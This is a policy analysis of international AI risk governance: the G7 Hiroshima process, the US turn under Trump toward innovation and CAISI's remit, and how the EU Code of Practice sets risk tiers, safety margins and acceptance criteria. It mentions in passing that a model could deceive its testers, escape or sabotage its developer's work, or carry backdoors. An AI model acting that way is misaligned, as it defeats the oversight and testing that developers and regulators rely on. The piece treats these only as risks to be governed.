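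The code suited the Biden administration well and added little to existing American policy. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by the Californian developer Inflection AI, describes the code as building on promises that companies made at the White House in July 2023. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed the day the code came out, went further by requiring the largest developers to send the government their test results.

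Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the G7 code of conduct remained in place. It is unclear whether his administration supports the Hiroshima process or simply hasn't withdrawn from it.

### The process under the Trump administration

At the G7's 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, 47% of all the commitments in the leaders' declarations concerned digital matters, according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. The leaders' AI statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, focuses on spreading AI through government and small businesses. When the G7 (2025) industry and digital ministers met in Montréal that December, they presented their work as a matter of economic competitiveness.

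The clearest evidence of American support comes from the digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026. The United States and the EU both took part, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). In their declaration, the G7 ministers commended the revised reporting framework and recognised it as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to AI risk more coherent. They also planned talks on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare, which governments would have to do before agreeing on a common level of risk. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* reported that AI's energy impact was a sticking point with the United States, and that the final text dealt with it only in terms of energy consumption. American negotiators were evidently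 reading the draft with care, so they could presumably have objected to the passage on Hiroshima too.

The wording has changed since 2023, however. The code of conduct aims at "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The 2026 declaration refers to "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI and a "pro-innovation approach" to risk, and uses "safe" only about children online. This probably reflects American preferences, though the text doesn't show who asked for the change. The declaration praises the reporting framework but doesn't mention the code the OECD built it on. It still covers misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but no longer mentions loss of control.

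G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three weeks later. The heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined a working session for the first time. The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI, and a group of cyber experts to share more information. The statement doesn't mention Hiroshima. Leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Most G7 members may have been more concerned with getting access to these models than with limiting them.

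The G7 returned to the subject of loss of control on 20 October, when its digital ministers met online with the United States and the EU attending. France issued a chair's statement after the discussion. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the statement warned of unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. Ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. The statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and named the Hiroshima reporting framework among the existing efforts to use.

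One option was a new high-level group to connect the G7's separate digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy channels, but ministers didn't decide to create it. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister had talked to his counterparts about a more ambitious idea, an AI safety organisation.

A chair's statement is the chair's account of a meeting, so it is weaker evidence of American agreement than the declaration in May. Fewer governments backed the next text from Paris, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which says the Hiroshima process helped lay the groundwork for cooperation. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publishing the non-sensitive results of evaluations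 in a standard format, and to complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

Six governments had signed the Paris Call by 9 November, including only two G7 members, France and Canada. Neither the United States nor the EU had signed, though the list remained open. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but that CeSIA said the document lacked teeth.

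| Text | Loss of control | Hiroshima process | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct, October 2023 | Only self-replication and training other models | The code is part of it | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Digital ministers' declaration, May 2026 | Absent | Commends the reporting framework | Took part | Took part |
| Evian growth statement, June 2026 | Absent | Absent | Took part | Took part |
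| Chair's statement, October 2026 | Named | Reporting framework is one of the tools to use | Attended | Attended |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Named | Credited as groundwork | Not an initial signatory | Not an initial signatory |

The Trump administration appears willing to support voluntary reporting by companies. It has shown much less sign of accepting the code as a standard for judging them, and it rejects global governance of AI. It will have more say from 2027, when the United States takes over the G7 presidency.

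### What the process could contribute to a ceiling

The best argument for building on the Hiroshima process is that the United States and the EU would not have to start again. Both accepted the code's list of harms in 2023, and both still take part in the G7's work on reporting. Several leading developers have answered the questionnaire. The process also has support well beyond the G7. Its Friends Group, a voluntary group of supporters, had 69 countries and the EU as members in August 2026.

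The Hiroshima process could be especially useful for measurement. The new questionnaire already combines tick-box answers with free text, so the OECD could ask each developer which test result would stop a release and publish the answers side by side. No government would have to change a law. The answers might be vague at first, but a company would find it awkward to stay vague once all its rivals had given figures.

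The code lacks most of what a risk ceiling would need. It sets no measurable level of risk, nobody independently verifies the reports, and a company that breaks the code or stops reporting faces no penalty under it. The process probably survived a change of US president in large part because it has never obliged an American company to do anything. Its survival is therefore poor evidence that the United States would accept a version with a binding limit.

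The other obstacle is that China is unlikely to agree to a text written by a group it can't join, and it prefers to work through the United Nations. DeepSeek and Zhipu are not among the organisations that pledged to report in May 2026, and the October statement described the G7 as valuable because like-minded countries can coordinate there. China might put similar requirements into its own document, as Chinese companies did with parts of the Seoul commitments.

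## The American turn from safety to innovation in 2025

During 2025 the Trump administration ended the reporting requirement for frontier developers, made AI dominance the aim of American policy and rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI. But it kept a government office to test models for dangerous capabilities. The administration may have stopped caring about catastrophic risk, or it may have come to treat that risk as a national security matter on which it would make its own judgements. The second interpretation would leave a little more room for a shared ceiling.

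### The orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office without giving a reason related to AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Biden's AI order 59th among 78 rescinded orders and memoranda. In the opening paragraphs, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism".

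Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This time he gave a reason that concerned AI, which was that some existing policies were acting as "barriers to American AI innovation". The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In its text, the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order.

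Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy or hindered it. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as appropriate, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

The administration therefore decided whether to keep a measure based on whether it hindered American dominance, rather than whether it reduced risk. Safety work could continue if it helped American companies or at least didn't slow them down, and most of what survived the year met that condition.

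In July, Trump's advisers wrote in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". They were apparently objecting to what might have come next, since the order had mainly required frontier developers to report to the government. In December, Trump called the order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a description that is hard to reconcile with a duty to send the government test results.

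### Vance's speech and the refusal to sign in Paris

Vice President Vance gave the fullest explanation of the new policy at the Paris summit on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

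He had two main arguments against restricting AI. He said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that those who ask for safety rules are very often the companies that already lead the market, so governments should ask whether a rule would benefit the public or the incumbent.

The second argument has merit, because large companies can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a small rival, but it is weak against the policy Trump had just revoked. Biden's general threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered only the largest developers, not the "startups and the grad students" whom Vance wanted to protect, though the lower threshold for biological models might have covered some smaller groups. A company that wants a rule for selfish reasons can also be right about the danger.

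Vance treated some AI capabilities as dangerous, but only in the hands of adversaries. He promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He did not reject international rules altogether, but asked for rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and invited other countries to follow the American model.

The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement and, according to Reuters, did not immediately explain why. CSIS says the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This is plausible because the text published by Canada's prime minister mentions gender equality, linguistic diversity and sustainable AI, and commits participants to starting a UN dialogue on AI governance.

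Britain also refused, but for almost the opposite reason. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address harder questions of national security.

The refusal to sign the Paris statement is poor evidence of how the United States would respond to a risk ceiling, because the statement didn't contain one. The United States might have been more willing to sign a text about weapons and cyberattacks that left out diversity and climate. The declaration that G7 digital ministers agreed with American participation in May 2026 was fairly close to such a text, although it also set no limit.

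### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test AI models. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute had no regulatory power.

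The list of CAISI's tasks is more informative than Lutnick's reasons:

- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
- compare American models with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the latter
- help industry write voluntary standards, and develop ways to measure and improve the security of AI systems
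- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"

The Commerce Department asked CAISI to concentrate its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software or corrects a novice's mistakes in growing a pathogen. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate in advance, partly because a model good at deceiving people might also deceive its testers. The department did not ask CAISI to look for signs of loss of control, though the list is open-ended and CAISI could still do so.

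Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the US AI Safety Institute's core mission would continue under a new name. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

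MacKenzie seems more accurate about testing, and Carvao about the work abroad. In Seoul, the United States planned to share testing guidelines and evaluation datasets with other countries through their safety institutes. A year later, the American body had explicit instructions to protect American companies from other governments' rules. It might still agree to a common test for biological weapons capability, but it would have reason to object if another government proposed to ban models that failed.

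### What the AI Action Plan kept

Trump's advisers published their AI action plan in July. They wrote that the United States was in a race for global dominance and whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. They called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". They wanted agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI, and the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations it had begun under Biden.

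The administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It did not ask NIST to remove anything about weapons. The administration objected to what it saw as social engineering, and much of the technical work on severe risks fell outside that objection.

The White House accepted that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", naming cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and explosives. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers, with help from agencies that had relevant expertise. Federal agencies were also to recruit leading AI researchers and keep the tests up to date.

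The stated reason for testing was that America leads in AI, so dangers found in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. This justifies testing even if the government never intends to restrict an American model, because the results serve as intelligence about future threats. The existence of a testing programme therefore doesn't show that the government would act on a bad result at home.

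The White House conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control of AI systems, and resistance to deliberate attack. Agencies and academics would also run a hackathon to test systems for transparency, control and security flaws.

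The plan's stated worry was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. It doesn't mention models escaping human control. Still, a method for finding out why a military system chose the wrong target might also help detect a model that is hiding its intentions. The Institute for Law & AI thought all three recommended actions looked useful for frontier security.

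CAISI was to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate. It was also to work with the security agencies to look for backdoors and measure what adversaries' models could do. Intelligence agencies and others were to collect and share information on foreign frontier projects.

The United States would need much of this capacity to check whether China was keeping to a shared limit, although it can't easily test models that Chinese companies haven't released. But if the same office tests Chinese models for both propaganda and dangerous capabilities, Chinese officials have an easy excuse to dismiss its findings on danger as political.

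**Biosecurity.** The plan's firmest safety measure applied to people who order synthetic DNA. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen the requested sequences and verify their customers. The White House wanted enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and it wanted other countries to adopt such measures too. It was thus willing to impose rules at the point where someone turns a design into a physical pathogen, but it asked AI developers only for partnership.

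The plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is harder to reconcile with its warnings about weapons. The White House left the decision to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer". A company can't recall weights once it has published them, and users can remove the safeguards. If CAISI found that a model gave serious help with a pathogen, the plan would not require the developer to keep the weights private.

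The change from Biden looks like this:

| Subject | Under Biden | Under Trump, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on large training runs | Required above 10^26 operations | Not required |
| Results of safety tests | Companies above the threshold had to submit them | Voluntary agreements with CAISI |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Named as dangers | Named as dangers |
| Evasion of human control | Named as a danger | A subject for research, but not named as a danger |
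| Acceptable level of risk | None, but a promise to work on thresholds | None |
| Testing body's role abroad | Sharing tests with other institutes | Resisting burdensome foreign rules |

Biden never set an American risk ceiling, so Trump had none to abolish. But under Trump the United States lost information that a government would need to set a ceiling, and it dropped its stated ambition to help write one.

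America's AI Action Plan complained that too many of the AI frameworks proposed by international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G7, promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct". It didn't name the G7's Hiroshima code, but that is an obvious candidate. On export controls, the plan preferred arrangements among groups of countries to relying only on multilateral treaty bodies. It also proposed exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are, in order to keep them out of rival countries. Similar technology might one day help to verify a limit on large training runs.

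### The UN speeches and the New Delhi summit

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a campaign to make countries comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, using a new "AI verification system". Fluegel (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, calls the declaration unexpected. The convention bans biological weapons but has no system for checking that states comply. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that the speech seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to creating one, though the title suggests a low opinion of the proposal's substance.

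Such a system would be hard to build. Software could search satellite images, trade records and scientific papers for signs of a weapons programme, but plenty of legitimate vaccine research looks similar. China and Russia would also have to trust the software and whoever trained it. Trump's proposal suggests that the administration still took engineered pathogens seriously and could imagine international checks on them. But he was proposing to use AI for inspections, whereas a risk ceiling would require somebody to inspect AI itself, so the proposal is much weaker evidence of whether the administration would accept checks on American AI companies.

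The following day the Security Council debated AI, as recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* described the tone as different from that of earlier American statements. In a 2025 statement to the UN committee that deals with disarmament, the U.S. government called UN control of AI "counterproductive" and insisted on national sovereignty. It also said it was ready to work with other countries to foster innovation.

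These positions are easier to reconcile than they first appear. The Biological Weapons Convention is an agreement between states about their own conduct, and enforcing it wouldn't give the UN any authority over OpenAI or Google. A shared ceiling wouldn't have to either, because the United States, China and the EU could each put the same limit into their own law and supervise their own developers without a central body. Kratsios's words rule out a world AI regulator, but they don't clearly rule out matching national limits.

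However, in its statement to the disarmament committee, the United States also promised to resist "unnecessary restrictions". Because it sets no limit domestically, it will probably consider an internationally negotiated limit unnecessary.

The United States held to this position at the next AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI. But this time the United States signed the summit's declaration, as did China. The declaration was voluntary and set no risk limit, so the signature is better evidence that the United States will join a loose international text than that it would accept a ceiling.

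### Did Washington drop catastrophic risk?

The US administration continued to treat AI misuse as a danger throughout 2025. It kept testing whether models could help people make biological weapons, tightened the screening of DNA orders, and raised the Biological Weapons Convention at the UN General Assembly. It would have had little reason to do these things if it had stopped believing in the danger. They don't prove that the work had enough money or staff, and Vance's contempt for "hand-wringing" can't have helped the people doing it.

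The claim that Washington dropped catastrophic risk in 2025 is mostly right about loss of control. Biden's order had named it as a danger, as had the texts that the United States endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul. In 2025 the subject survived mainly as a research problem about making AI reliable enough for the armed forces. The White House did promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", but that phrase could cover almost any risk, including loss of control.

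The national security reading explains more of the record, including the emphasis on Chinese models and the insistence on sovereignty. It also fits the government's return to pre-release checks in June 2026, which would be strange if officials had thought the risks imaginary. But "kept the judgement for itself" overstates what the administration did in 2025. It had kept the right to judge but had not yet used it, and had not said which test result would be too dangerous or what it would do about one.

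Under the national security framing, a ceiling would also have to be weighed against the risk of delay, which is often seen as the larger risk. Suppose officials think that releasing a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. They also think that holding it back adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance that China gains a decisive military lead, which they consider about as bad. Anyone who accepted these invented numbers would release the model, even though this would exceed a ceiling of 1 in 100,000.

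In 2025 the Trump administration treated competition with China as a reason to develop AI faster. That competition could also be a reason to negotiate. If China had to hold back its own models under the same limit, and the United States could verify its compliance, delay would be less dangerous and the United States would give up much less by accepting a strict ceiling. The administration didn't publicly explore this possibility.

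## How the EU decides whether systemic risk is acceptable

Since 2 August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The law doesn't specify how much risk may remain. A voluntary code of practice partly fills that gap. A developer that signs it promises to proceed with a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable under written criteria. The developer chooses these criteria but has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

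### Which models the law covers

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Systemic risk is narrower. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model.

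This definition would fit awkwardly into a shared ceiling because it depends on what the best models can do at the time. A model at the frontier today may be well behind it in two years, even though it could still help just as much with a weapon. The Act also requires developers to address systemic risks "at Union level". That would cover a pandemic that reaches Europe, but arguably not an attack on Brazil's power grid.

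It is hard to tell whether a model matches the frontier, so the Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 51, the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The threshold originally covered only a handful of models. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the text from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months and noted that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. The European Commission's *General-purpose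 AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, but it was still 10^25 at the end of July 2026.

A low threshold spreads the AI Office's attention over more companies, many of which probably pose little catastrophic risk, without making the EU's rules any stricter for the models that matter most.

Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, and Article 55 of the Act gives them four further duties:

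- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risk but doesn't contain the word "acceptable", so a developer could halve a risk and argue that it had complied, however large the remaining risk was. Developers may use a code of practice to show that they comply, at least until the EU publishes a formal European standard. Those that follow neither have to offer "alternative adequate means" for the Commission to assess.

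The current code dates from July 2025. It is a voluntary tool drafted by independent experts, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Following the code makes compliance easier to show but doesn't conclusively prove it.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess its models and decide whether their risks are acceptable. It then runs lighter tests during development, completes a full assessment at least once before release, and monitors the model afterwards.

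The full assessment starts with identifying the risks. The developer draws up its own list, for which the Code suggests examples as varied as major accidents, concentration of power, loss of privacy and harm to non-human welfare. A risk stays on the list only if it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. Whatever else is on it, the developer must always assess four specified risks:

- CBRN attacks or accidents, for example because a model makes a weapon much easier to build or much more damaging
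- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, in which a model strategically distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Unlike the ministers' statement in Seoul, the Code's entry on weapons covers misuse by anyone, including a government.

For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios. In one, a student with some laboratory training might use the model to find out why a virus won't grow. The developer looks for relevant information outside the model, such as past incidents or expert opinion, and tests the model. Testing might include a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended to find behaviour nobody thought to look for.

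The next step is risk modelling, which traces how a model's capabilities could lead to actual harm. The test might show that the model solves the student's problem, but the student would still need to obtain the virus, grow enough of it and release it.

Measure 3.4 then requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, though not necessarily in numbers. The Code's examples of adequate estimates include a single word such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and a range of percentages and damages in euros. A developer could therefore call the risk of an engineered pandemic moderate without saying whether it meant a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

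This flexibility is defensible, since a precise figure might look scientific without being so. But the flexibility also makes different developers' estimates very hard to compare, and a shared ceiling would depend on such comparisons.

The Code also includes a recital on the precautionary principle, which signatories recognise as important where the science "does not yet permit a complete assessment". The recital's only specific conclusion is that developers should consider where current trends in adoption and research are leading when they identify risks. For example, if models are rapidly getting better at laboratory work, a developer should probably list biological weapons as a risk before its own model can help anyone make one. The Code deals with uncertainty about whether to hold back a model mainly through the safety margin, and the recital does not call for holding one back whenever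 a developer is unsure about a risk.

### Tiers, acceptance criteria and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 contains the rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, the developer must set systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk defined by what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For any other systemic risk, the developer can use a different kind of criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

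A tier sets a ceiling on risk only in combination with the safeguards required at that tier. Suppose a developer tests models on laboratory troubleshooting and defines tier 1 as a score below 30%, tier 2 as 30% to 60%, and tier 3 as above 60%. Its Framework might require a filter on biology questions at tier 2, and both the filter and identity checks on users at tier 3. A tier 3 model could then be acceptable with both safeguards but not with the filter alone. The developer has to justify why the safeguards it requires at each tier keep the risk acceptable.

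A developer must always define a tier that its model hasn't reached, so once a model reaches the top tier, the developer has to add a higher one and outline the safeguards it would need. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This is one of the Code's more useful requirements because it gives the AI Office some warning.

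The Code never defines "acceptable". Its glossary circularly describes acceptance criteria as the criteria signatories use to decide whether systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) paraphrases Measure 4.1 as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". The actual text is weaker, because it requires measurable tiers but lets a developer explain in words how a tier leads it to judge the risk acceptable.

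Before making that judgement, the developer must add a safety margin to allow for error. The margin has to take account of:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the tests
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as testers who failed to draw out everything the model can do
- safeguards that might not work, because users get round them or switch them off, or because something subverts them

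In the laboratory example, a model that scores 55% would be in tier 2. If earlier tests had understated models' abilities by about 8 points, a careful developer would treat the score as 63% and apply the safeguards for tier 3. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify its size.

### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. This covers training and internal use as well as sale. That scope matters for loss of control because a model could escape or sabotage its developer's work before it reaches any customer.

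If the developer finds that the risks aren't acceptable, or can foresee that they soon won't be, it must make them acceptable before going on. It may have to restrict the model, keep it off the market, withdraw it or recall it. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The decision before release is much more important for open-weight models because nobody can effectively recall them.

Companies made a similar promise in Seoul, but the Code adds a safety margin, a measurable scale and a regulator that receives their reasoning.

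The developer sends that reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used, and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The developer must also describe how it made the decision, including whether external evaluators or other outside parties influenced it. Elsewhere in the report, it must provide all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office doesn't have to rely on the developer's summary.

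The report is due by the time the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it first sends an interim report that explains why it considers the risk acceptable. Developers generally have to update the report every six months for their most capable models. The AI Office doesn't have to approve anything before release, so under the Code the European public may be exposed to a risk before any official has read the developer's justification for it.

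### How two developers can accept different risks

An example with invented numbers shows how much the Code leaves open. Developers A and B have each built a model with the same abilities. Both estimate that 50 people a year will seriously try to use such a model to make a pathogen that would kill 1,000 people. Without safeguards, the model would raise each person's chance of success by 1 in 5,000, so the expected number of extra attacks a year is

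50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01

or a yearly chance of about 1 in 100. Both developers have safeguards that stop 99% of these attempts, which reduces the chance to 1 in 10,000. Both multiply it by five as a safety margin. They have different limits, however:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an attack, with safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, with the safety margin | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
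| Highest chance the developer accepts | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Decision | Hold back and add safeguards | Release |

To get below its limit, A would need safeguards that stop 99.98% of attempts. It might offer the model only to biologists whose identities it has checked, while B sells a model with the same abilities to everyone.

Both can argue that they comply, because each has defined its tiers, applied a margin and given reasons. A can point out that France uses the same figure as its limit for damage to a reactor core. B can argue that its limit amounts to at most one expected death a year worldwide, which is small compared with the lives the model might save through medical research. The AI Office could tell B that its reasons aren't good enough, but the Code contains no number that would settle the argument.

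Agreeing on a limit wouldn't be enough either. If A adopted B's limit of 1 in 1,000 but used a margin of 20, its figure would be 1 in 500, which is above the limit, so it would still have to hold the model back.

The Code's criteria apply to the risks from each model, both individually and combined. They don't set a limit on the total risk from all of a company's models or from the whole industry.

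In reality, the difference between A and B would probably be harder to see. Both might describe the remaining risk as "low", and an official who read their reports side by side might not notice that one company was accepting a hundred times as much risk as the other.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

If a new model poses no more of a given risk than one the developer has already assessed, the developer doesn't need to give outside evaluators free access to study the model for that risk after release. If this is true of every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

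To qualify for a particular risk, the new model must meet three conditions compared with a "safe reference model". First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, allowing for negligible error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference between the models, such as in architecture or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

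The rule makes sense for a small or cheap version of an existing model, where repeating the full assessment would waste testers' time. It is also better than the marginal comparisons that many companies make with their rivals' models. The developer must know enough about the reference model, including its parameters, to have assessed it fully, so a competitor's closed model will rarely qualify.

The choice of reference model is a weak point. A model can qualify if it has been through the full process or if it went on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. A model that qualifies by date need not have been assessed under the Code, although there must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025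 into compliance with the Act.

Small increases could also add up. Once a similarly safe model has had its own full assessment, it can become the reference for the next one. If a company disregarded a one-percentage-point rise each time, its tenth new model could score ten points higher than the original. Every model must still pass the acceptability test, so this would mostly weaken outside scrutiny rather than the limit itself.

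In cybersecurity, the Code does let one developer's choices lower the standard for others. Signatories don't have to protect a model against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it means a Chinese company that releases a strong open-weight model can reduce the security expected of its American competitors under European law.

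### How companies have filled in the tiers

Many developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so the Code partly formalises what they were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares company practices with the Code's safety measures. Such a comparison can show that a requirement is practicable because companies already do something like it. It is less useful for finding out whether two companies accept the same amount of risk.

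The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists frameworks current in late 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud. The American frameworks mostly have the form the Code requires, with capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for instance, has two levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

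These levels are based on capabilities, as the Code requires, but "meaningful" help can be measured only if OpenAI also decides which test result counts as meaningful. The company can change that decision without rewording the level.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contains an actual number. The company would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as questions about making biological weapons. That is admirably easy to check. However, it measures how well the safeguards work and not what the model can do, so it wouldn't be enough to define a tier under the Code. A persistent user who can rephrase a question 20 times might also find a 1 in 20 limit quite generous.

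Company frameworks covered the four specified risks unevenly. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but had dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The Code requires every signatory to set tiers for manipulation, so some companies probably had to write criteria they would otherwise have left out.

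A company can also keep a separate document for the EU. METR (2025) published a template for one in August 2025, based mainly on the Code, with sections on risk acceptance, similarly safe models and the time until models reach higher risk tiers. Each company fills in the template's placeholders itself, so two companies could use it and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

In July 2026, OpenAI explained how its safety work aligns with the Code, as *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps a capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons but no longer promises to keep risk at an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do.

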